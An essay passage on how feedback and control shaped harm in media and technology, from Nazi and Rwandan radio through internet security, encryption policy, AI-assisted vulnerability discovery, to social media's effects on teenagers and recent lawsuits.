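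The effect of radio reversed in the five weeks between Hitler becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933 and the election on 5 March. Areas with better reception now saw larger Nazi gains. Later broadcasts helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. Anti-Semitic propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had a long history, and it backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been weak.

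The comparison is careful, but it measures where people could hear the radio, not who listened. Transmitters stood near large cities, whose voters differed from others in ways that statistical adjustments may not fully capture. The March 1933 election was also far from free, because stormtroopers attacked opponents and the government closed their newspapers. This intimidation would distort the result only if it was worse where reception was good, which is possible. Other Nazi propaganda may have achieved less than people assume. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) found that Hitler's public speeches between 1927 and 1933 had little effect on the vote.

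In 1932 Franz von Papen's conservative government removed the remaining private shareholders from German broadcasting and put it more firmly under the state. Hitler took over the system about six months later, so the Nazis didn't have to build a propaganda network or buy one from hundreds of owners.

Private radio might have been no better than state control. Alfred Hugenberg, a nationalist politician who joined Hitler's first cabinet, already owned newspapers and Germany's largest film company. If he had also owned radio stations, he might have helped the Nazis sooner. State control slowed the Nazis for a few years, if Adena and colleagues are right, but it then helped them throughout their twelve years in power.

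### Rwanda

In March 1992 Rwanda's state station, Radio Rwanda, broadcast a false warning of a plot by the Tutsi minority, and people killed hundreds of Tutsi in the Bugesera region. Opposition parties forced out the official responsible, and the station became more moderate. Hardliners from the Hutu majority then started a private station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), with backing from people close to the president. The information minister, an opposition politician, twice summoned its managers to warn them about incitement. He had legal authority over the station but not enough political power to stop it, and soldiers murdered him on the first day of the genocide in April 1994. Radio Rwanda soon joined in the incitement.

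At least half a million people died in about 100 days during the Rwandan genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much the radio station RTLM contributed. Hills block FM signals, so reception can differ between neighbouring villages for reasons unrelated to politics. He compared each village's reception with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of those who took part, to the station. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, as killings in one village drew in people from neighbouring ones.

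Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of killing, because the courts relied on local testimony and some communities accused people more readily than others. If broadcasts also affected who later spoke up, Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate would be wrong. Scott Straus (2007) interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and most said that officials, neighbours or armed groups had recruited them in person. He thinks radio mattered mainly by reinforcing local leaders. The two accounts are compatible if a broadcast persuaded a few men in a village, who then recruited the others. Even on Yanagizawa-Drott's figures, about 90 per cent of participation would have happened without RTLM.

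### Who inherits the controls

Private ownership didn't prevent hate radio in Rwanda or the United States. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, bought time on commercial stations in the 1930s and used it for increasingly anti-Semitic speeches to millions of listeners. American broadcasters pushed most of his programmes off the air after adopting a stricter code in 1939, partly because they feared the government would act if they didn't. Many separate owners could drop his programmes without giving any one official the power to silence a speaker.

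How dangerous controls become in worse hands depends on what they allow. A hostile official who took over Part 68 would have found voltage limits and test procedures, which are of little use for punishing an enemy. The "public interest" test in American broadcasting is much more useful for that, as press licensing was. In September 1972 Richard Nixon said on tape that *The Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences, and people with links to him soon challenged the licences of two of its stations in Florida. The FCC renewed them, but only after the newspaper had spent heavily on defending itself. In 2021 Hungary's media council, whose members the ruling party had chosen, forced the opposition-friendly station Klubrádió off the air. The council refused to renew its licence, citing breaches of its reporting duties. Klubrádió could continue online, where it didn't need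 a frequency.

Opponents of government access to encrypted messages also worry about who will hold that power in the future. Their concern is reasonable even if they trust the current government, since Weimar officials probably didn't expect Hitler to take over the radio system they were building. But a government that ignores the law can seize private transmitters too. Narrow rules and scattered ownership make a takeover slower and more visible, which helps only if courts, voters or rival politicians can still resist it.

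## Internet security and encryption

Unlike boilermakers, makers of internet software can send repairs to copies that people already own. This has made many widely used products safer, but it has worked badly where the people able to repair a flaw aren't harmed by it. Governments have tried hardest to take central control of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Some of those attempts created weaknesses that lasted for decades.

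### Working code first

The internet moves data in small packets, each with a destination address in a common format. Machines along the route can forward a packet without checking whether it holds part of an email or part of a film, so anyone with a connection can offer a new service. Tim Berners-Lee put the web on the internet in 1991 without asking the owners of the networks that would carry it.

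The engineers who maintain the internet's protocols, the rules computers follow to communicate, usually adopt a standard after somebody has a working program. One of them, David Clark, summed up their approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". For many years a protocol could not advance beyond the first stage of standardisation until two independently written programs had used it to communicate with each other.

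The rival plan, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), began with the standards. In the late 1970s, computer industry representatives set out to design a comprehensive set of them (Russell, 2013, *The Internet That Wasn't*). Committees of competing companies and governments then argued for more than a decade. The US government told its agencies to buy OSI-compatible products from 1990, but most buyers preferred TCP/IP, the internet's protocols, which already worked. Price may also have helped TCP/IP, since OSI's standards were expensive printed volumes and the internet's were free online, as PC Gamer notes.

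Central planning only partly explains why OSI lost. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, largely accepts Russell's history but adds that TCP/IP had a head start, and that people prefer to join the network that others already use. The US Defense Department, a central authority, created part of this lead by paying for TCP/IP's development and ordering every computer on ARPAnet to switch to it in January 1983. But in 1992, internet engineers revolted when a senior board chose an OSI protocol as the basis for the internet's next addressing system. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, recalls that this protocol had a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and that the engineers objected to the board choosing it before they had finished comparing the options.

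OSI's defeat provides little evidence about security, because OSI never carried enough traffic to attract serious attacks. The internet's early designers mostly knew and trusted one another. Their basic protocols did not check who had sent a packet, and an attacker could connect a machine to the network as easily as Berners-Lee had.

### From the Morris worm to monthly patches

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He apparently wanted to see how far it would spread, but it copied itself so often that computers slowed to a halt. The usual estimate, which was partly a guess, is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Programmers worked out a fix within about a day, but many sites didn't receive it because they had disconnected from the network.

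The Defense Department's research agency responded within weeks by funding CERT, the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT collected reports of flaws and passed on the fixes, so the government was funding a feedback channel for makers it did not control. Nobody has a good measure of how much this helped. CERT counted 6 incidents in 1988 and 137,529 in 2003, but the internet grew thousands of times larger over the same period.

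By the early 2000s, worms were spreading too fast for people to respond. Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours in July 2001. In January 2003, Slammer infected about 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and put some cash machines out of service. In both cases, Microsoft had already released a patch, a small update that repairs a flaw. The patch for the flaw Slammer used had been available for six months.

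Microsoft's customers were losing patience, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its programmers looked for flaws. From October 2003 it released patches on a fixed day each month so that customers could plan for them, and in 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall by default. By Microsoft's own count, people disclosed 66 flaws in Windows Vista's first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP's. The count doesn't adjust for how hard researchers were looking, but they were probably looking harder by the time Vista came out.

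Outsiders who find a software flaw must decide when to publish it. Publishing at once helps attackers, but a maker who can keep a flaw quiet may never fix it. The industry's usual compromise, as the AI company Anthropic describes it, is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, reported that makers took 52 days on average to fix them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

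Web encryption also spread without a law requiring it. Websites once sent most pages unencrypted, so anyone on the route could read or alter them. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, a non-profit group began to give away the certificates that encrypted sites need, and Google's browser later marked unencrypted sites as "not secure". The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40 per cent at the end of 2015 to about 80 per cent in 2020. A few browser makers had enough power to push millions of site owners into encrypting, so the change was not entirely decentralised. Encryption protects only the connection, and a fraudulent website can have a valid certificate.

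### Flaws that nobody had a reason to fix

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that many systems are insecure because the people who guard them don't suffer the consequences when they fail. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could more easily insist that their systems were sound and the customer was mistaken. British banks nevertheless spent more on security than American banks, and suffered more fraud, because their staff had grown careless.

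Anderson thought software companies had a similar problem. The first product to attract many users often takes the whole market, so a company does better to ship early and fix flaws later. Its licence usually disclaims responsibility for losses. Users also have little incentive to protect others. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's point that someone might pay $100 to protect their own computer from attack but not $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. Microsoft's change of course fits the argument, since it came when large customers were suffering and could threaten to buy from someone else.

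Internet routing is harder to improve because no single network gains much by acting alone. Networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and for decades the neighbours accepted these claims without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally announced itself to other networks as the route to YouTube, which took the site offline in many countries for about two hours. Network operators have since developed signed records that expose many false claims, and by 2024 these covered about half of all routes. But the records help only when other networks check them, and they don't catch every kind of false route.

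Makers of cheap connected devices get even weaker feedback. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and video recorders, many of which still had their factory-set passwords. Its operators used them to flood other companies with traffic, and one attack made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many Americans. The devices still worked, so their owners didn't complain, just as drivers had no reason to complain about leaded petrol. Britain banned easily guessed default passwords in 2024.

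Companies also build their products on free code that volunteers maintain. OpenSSL, which encrypts connections for a large share of the web, received about $2,000 a year in donations until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw that had exposed passwords and keys for two years. In December 2021, a serious flaw turned up in Log4j, a volunteer-run tool inside so many products that many companies didn't know they were using it. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites both as cases where one defect in shared code affected a huge number of systems.

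In 2024 a contributor hid a back door in XZ, a compression tool, after spending more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and found the cause before most users had installed the new version. It helped that anyone could inspect the code, but the discovery depended heavily on his curiosity.

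### The losses, and a European law

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, and complaints to the FBI rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597 in a year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the losses (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). Much of it involved fake investments, in which criminals persuade people to send money through software that works as intended, so patches can do little to prevent it. Safer software may even have led some criminals to deceive people instead of attacking their machines.

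The figures also leave out a lot of damage from hacking. Victims of ransomware, which locks up files until the owner pays, reported only $32.3 million in losses. The FBI warns that many victims don't include lost business or repair costs (Security Point Break, 2026). Because the FBI counts only what people choose to report, its totals can't show whether an hour online has become more or less risky.

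The European Union has begun to make feedback compulsory through its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software. The Act's first duties for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month.

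Until then, companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The reporting duty applies to products already on sale, while most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026). The reporting duty also continues after a maker stops supporting a product, although the maker's duty to handle flaws ends with the support period (Addleshaw Goddard). A regulator could therefore learn that criminals are attacking an old camera that no one is required to repair.

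This is shared oversight, and it addresses part of Anderson's problem, because the maker of a hijacked camera can now be fined. But when the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that officials would hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which spies or criminals might steal and governments might use for surveillance. It is too early to know whether the duties have reduced attacks.

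### More flaws than fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, through its Project Glasswing programme. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Mozilla's announcement that it fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single release of its Firefox browser. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could at last find them all. That may be possible for a program with a paid security team, although programmers add new flaws as they write new code.

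Volunteer projects are receiving reports of flaws faster than they patch them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in free software and knew of 97 patches, according to a post on an Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates it sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about 3 patches a day. The share patched doubled to 12 per cent, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

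These numbers overstate the backlog of real flaws, because people hadn't checked all the reports before Anthropic sent them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 were not security flaws. It also quotes Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, who found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. But some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count of fixes may be too low.

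Checking the reports takes up much of the maintainers' time. OpenSSL used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now receives as many as 70, according to *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article that comes from the project itself. Of just over 400 reports in a year, 43 led to a published flaw. Google stopped accepting reports to its reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October, after a surge in invalid submissions (TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*). Anderson's argument applies here too, since the companies that send the reports leave much of the checking to people they don't employ. But Anthropic tries to include a patch, and it offers maintainers free tools.

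Attackers don't yet seem to have gained much from the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only two known to have been exploited. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) describes a forecast of about 66,000 published flaws in 2026, while the share that defenders must fix urgently has held steady.

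The main worry is the time between finding a flaw and repairing it. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same ones (Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026)). But many companies can't install repairs that fast. The security firm Tuskira estimated that three to five months pass between a private report and a working fix on a company's own systems (Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026)). If that delay doesn't shrink, attackers will be able to read about serious flaws while many companies are still running the flawed code.

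For now, access to the strongest models gives defenders some protection. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic offers its least restricted versions only to a small group, whose members it vets with the US government. *iMessage from Claude Mythos*, a column in The Indian Express, objects to a private corporation deciding who may use such a model. It also predicts that other developers will build the same capability without such limits, which would make the protection temporary. AI agents have also begun to carry out attacks themselves, which leaves less time for repairs.

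### Export limits and the Clipper chip

For most of the 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, decrypted a message from the export version of Netscape's browser by trying about half the possible keys, which took eight days on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so searching for a 128-bit key, the length used in the American version, would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

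Export limits didn't keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters published the code as a book, which the rules allowed them to export. The government removed most of the limits in 2000, partly because American companies were losing sales.

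Many websites still accepted export-grade encryption in 2015. That year, researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers and servers into using it through two weaknesses, FREAK and Logjam. FREAK affected more than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted, and Logjam affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites. American users were exposed as well, although the export limits had never applied to them. Software makers share the blame because they could have removed the old code at any time after 2000, but they wrote it only because the government required it.

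The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, would have given telephone users strong encryption while letting the police decrypt their calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key and would release the halves for an authorised wiretap. On each call the chip sent a block of data that identified the key the police needed, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

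Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, reported in 1994 that the check was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted a false one, usually in less than an hour. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police could not decrypt it. A determined criminal could therefore defeat the chip's purpose, though Blaze hadn't shown that strangers could listen to calls. The National Security Agency (NSA) had kept much of the design secret, so few outsiders could have spotted the mistake sooner. Hardly anyone outside government bought the chip, and the administration soon abandoned it.

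### Wiretaps and the case for access

In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that the police could tap them with a court order. In 2024 US officials disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The hackers took large numbers of call records, listened to some calls by political figures and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. US security officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

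The hackers seem to have entered through ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched equipment, so the wiretap law probably didn't cause the breach. But the law did ensure that the networks contained tools valuable to intruders. More direct evidence comes from Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used tapping functions built into Vodafone's exchanges to eavesdrop on about 100 people, including the prime minister.

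The police also have a serious case for access to encrypted messages. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a British government spokesperson points out that a judge can authorise officers to search a suspect's home, car or parcels, and says that "the online world is no different". Some crimes leave little evidence besides messages. In 2020, French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and European police agencies later said its messages had led to more than 6,500 arrests. Companies that can't read messages also can't scan them for known images of child abuse, and the children in those images had no say in how secure the service should be.

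Defenders of access also argue that it doesn't require a weak cipher like the export-grade ones. In 2018 two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could secretly add an officer to a suspect's group chat without changing the encryption. Apple already holds the keys to most ordinary iCloud backups and gives the police data when they have a valid warrant. Nobody has publicly shown that those keys have ever been stolen.

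In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Most independent cryptographers conclude that someone else will eventually exploit any means of access created for the police. Neither side has good figures on how often that would happen compared with how many crimes the access would solve.

### The British order to Apple

In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud data. The order targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores encryption keys only on users' devices, so that Apple can't read most of their files. A court filing indicated that the order covered users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025 instead of building a way to read the protected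 files.

After US officials objected, Britain dropped that demand and issued a narrower one that applied only to British users, which Apple has also challenged (Singh, in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*). On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin reports that officials had refused to acknowledge this for almost two years. The tribunal will hear arguments about whether the notice was lawful in the first half of 2027. Until then British users can't have Advanced Data Protection, although iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in a conversation hold the keys (TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*).

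The government says its powers have strict safeguards and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but secrecy makes the decision harder to correct. Blaze could test a Clipper chip because he could get hold of one, but outside researchers can't test a system they aren't allowed to know about.

The police can also break into a suspect's own device, which leaves everyone else's encryption intact. But this usually depends on a flaw that the maker hasn't fixed, so it gives governments a reason to keep some flaws secret. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years, until somebody stole its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled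 thousands of appointments. If AI models help makers fix such flaws faster, the police will have fewer ways into a suspect's phone and will probably press companies harder to build in access.

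## Social media

Social media companies can change their products overnight, as other software makers do to fix security flaws. They can also try each change on millions of people first, and no earlier industry ran so many experiments on its own products. The companies became very good at holding people's attention, but they seldom tested how this affected users' mental health. Researchers still disagree about how much harm it does.

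### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, a company randomly splits users into two groups. Group A keeps the current version of the product and group B gets a new one. Because the split is random, the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from either the new version or luck.

Luck matters less as the groups grow. If each group has *n* users, and their daily time on the app has a standard deviation of *σ* (a measure of how much users differ), the typical error in the comparison is *σ*√(2/*n*). Suppose, with invented figures, that *σ* is 30 minutes. With 400 users in each group, the error is about two minutes, so the company could easily miss a real gain of three minutes. With a million in each group, the error is about 2.5 seconds, so the company can detect a gain of six seconds a day, and a hundred such gains would add ten minutes.

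Companies used these tests mainly to increase the time users spent and their "engagement", such as likes, comments and shares, because the companies earn money from advertising. In 2017 Facebook's ranking system began to count an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook stopped counting the angry face in 2020. According to internal documents that the Washington Post obtained, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Iteration reduced this harm, but only after staff had measured it and argued about it for years.

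A harm that nobody measures can't affect which version a company chooses. Suppose a change raises the share of users who become depressed within a year from 10 per cent to 10.1 per cent. A test with a million users in each group could detect this, but only if the company asked them about their mood and waited a year. A test that counts clicks for two weeks would miss it, much as drivers missed the harm from leaded petrol. Some harms also spread between the groups. If a girl's beauty filter makes her classmates feel ugly, some of them may be in the group without the filter, so both groups feel worse and the comparison shows little difference.

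Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, asked jurors in 2026 why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). One answer comes from Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), who found that American college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, but would pay $28 to have everyone give it up, themselves included. Many students seemed to use TikTok mainly because everyone else did.

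Companies have occasionally studied users' well-being. In 2012 Facebook hid some cheerful or gloomy posts from part of a sample of 689,003 users, and found that people who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly fewer positive words. Publishing the result caused an outcry, which probably discouraged companies from publishing more. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that Meta ran a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that it then dropped the research. Meta says the study's method was flawed.

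### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded websites from many of the lawsuits that push other makers to fix defects. The law doesn't treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 case in which a New York court held Prodigy, an online service, responsible for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Section 230 let companies remove some bad posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

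Courts have read Section 230 broadly. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that it protected Grindr, a dating app, from a lawsuit by a man whose former partner had used fake profiles to send more than 1,000 strangers to his home and workplace. The man and people close to him had complained to Grindr about 100 times, but the company had little legal reason to act. Defenders of the law argue that without it, small forums and review sites couldn't survive the expense of defending every user's post in court, and large ones would delete anything controversial. Both effects seem likely, but the law also spared companies from paying for much of the harm they could have prevented.

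In 2021, however, another appeals court let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents blamed Snap's design of the app, not anything a user had posted.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The share of American high-school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28 per cent in 2011 to 42 per cent in 2021, while smartphones and social media spread. Many other things changed over those years, so the timing alone can't show that smartphones or social media caused the rise.

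Facebook's early history provides a better test, because the site opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they put at about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. They found evidence that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Because the study compared whole colleges, its estimate includes any harm to students who never joined. However, the students were mostly adults, and Facebook then had no like button, no phone app and, for most of the period, no news feed.

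Other researchers paid people to leave social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) recruited about 1,700 American Facebook users who would accept $102 or less to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and randomly chose which of them would do so. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, though they knew less about the news. A larger study with Meta's cooperation (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) followed about 35,000 users before the 2020 election. Leaving for six weeks instead of one improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Participants knew that they had left, so some may have felt better because they expected to. Their friends also stayed on the apps, so these studies provide little evidence about what would happen if everyone left.

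Sceptics doubt that such findings explain the troubles of teenagers. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in thousands of ways, because the choice of questions and adjustments can change the answer. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, and its negative association with well-being was weaker than that of wearing glasses. Jean Twenge and colleagues (2020) objected that the analysis combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

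Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, questions whether social media is causing the rise in teenage mental illness. In a 2024 review of Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which blames phones and social media for that rise, she argued that most of the evidence is correlational. Studies that follow young people over time, she wrote, tend to suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently. She also worried that blaming social media would distract from other causes.

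The two sides' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. An association that explains 0.4 per cent of the variation is a correlation of about 0.06, so teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation higher score, on average, about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being. The experiments found effects of roughly that size, although they measured something different. A small average effect can still matter. If 10 per cent of students are above a threshold for depression and everyone's score worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, the share above it rises to about 11.6 per cent, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

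Social media probably makes some users slightly unhappier on average, and a minority may suffer much more. Researchers still disagree about whether it caused most of the rise in teenage depression, and nobody has run a long randomised experiment on children that could settle the question.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. They called the company's response slow and ineffective. Activists had been warning Facebook since 2013, yet Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company could read Burmese. In November 2018 Facebook admitted it had not done enough to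 stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence".

Facebook counted the posts against the Rohingya as engagement, while the Rohingya had few ways to make the company listen. But nobody has estimated how much of the violence in Myanmar Facebook caused, in the way that David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the effect of hate radio in Rwanda. The army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, and it had its own reasons and the means to do so again.

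### American juries and states

The first personal injury case to reach a jury concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian who said she had begun using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by challenging the design of the apps, including endless feeds, autoplaying videos and constant notifications. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn of the risks (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). It awarded her $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

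The verdict doesn't resolve the scientific dispute. KIOS reports that jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, a standard that allows for other causes. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and said that her therapist had never listed social media as a factor. Even if the jury was right about her, one case can't show how common such harm is.

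Six million dollars is also a tiny sum for Meta, which had roughly $200 billion in revenue in 2025. The states had more leverage. In August, less than ten days into another trial, Meta agreed to a proposed settlement with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta would pay about $11.7 billion over ten years, plus up to $5 billion if rivals sign comparable agreements (The Korea Times, *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook*, 2026). Roughly $10 billion in legal expenses tied to the deal helped cut Meta's operating income by 37 per cent that quarter (Los Angeles Times, *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*, 2026).

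The settlement would limit teenagers to two hours a day by default and block most features from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent changes the settings. It would also hide the number of likes and offer a feed that isn't personalised. The default matters a great deal. Only 1.1 per cent of teenagers used Meta's existing optional daily limit, according to an internal document cited in The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. Meta therefore knew that the optional limit had almost no effect, but it had little commercial reason to turn it on for everyone.

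Competition makes it harder for a company to act alone. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the plan would work only if Meta's rivals joined, because teenagers move between dozens of apps (KMUW's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026)). He has an obvious interest in seeing rivals face the same limits, but he has a point, because a company that limits its teenage users may lose them. If the rivals sign, the limit would fall to an hour per app and the night-time block would grow by three hours.

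An independent auditor will assess how well the changes work, for five years according to the Illinois Attorney General or ten according to The Korea Times. This could supply some of the missing feedback if the auditor measures teenagers' health as well as Meta's compliance. The remaining lawsuits may provide less evidence. About 9,800 injury cases were pending in November (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). All four companies in the second Los Angeles case settled before a jury could decide it (UA.News, *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*). Such settlements pay the plaintiffs without testing whether the platforms caused the alleged harm.

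States can also avoid that question by suing for deception. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and harmful content. Meta, which plans to appeal, objected that the jury never found that anyone in New Mexico was harmed (Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

### Australia's minimum age

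Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children who keep an account face no penalty.

The online safety regulator surveyed families before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Half of those who kept an account said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. The share of parents unaware that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent.

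Use fell less than account ownership, because children can watch many videos without logging in. In one survey, 81.5 per cent of children still used a restricted platform, down only 4.4 percentage points (Holt, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, 2026). An independent study of 408 adolescents had similar results, and some of them used fake accounts or other people's (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026).

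The government blames the companies. It has raised the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and expects to take five platforms to court, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. Reddit and a rights group are also challenging the law, and in November they argued in the High Court that it restricts political communication (Outlook India's *Australia's Highest Court Hears Challenge To Social Media Ban For Children*).

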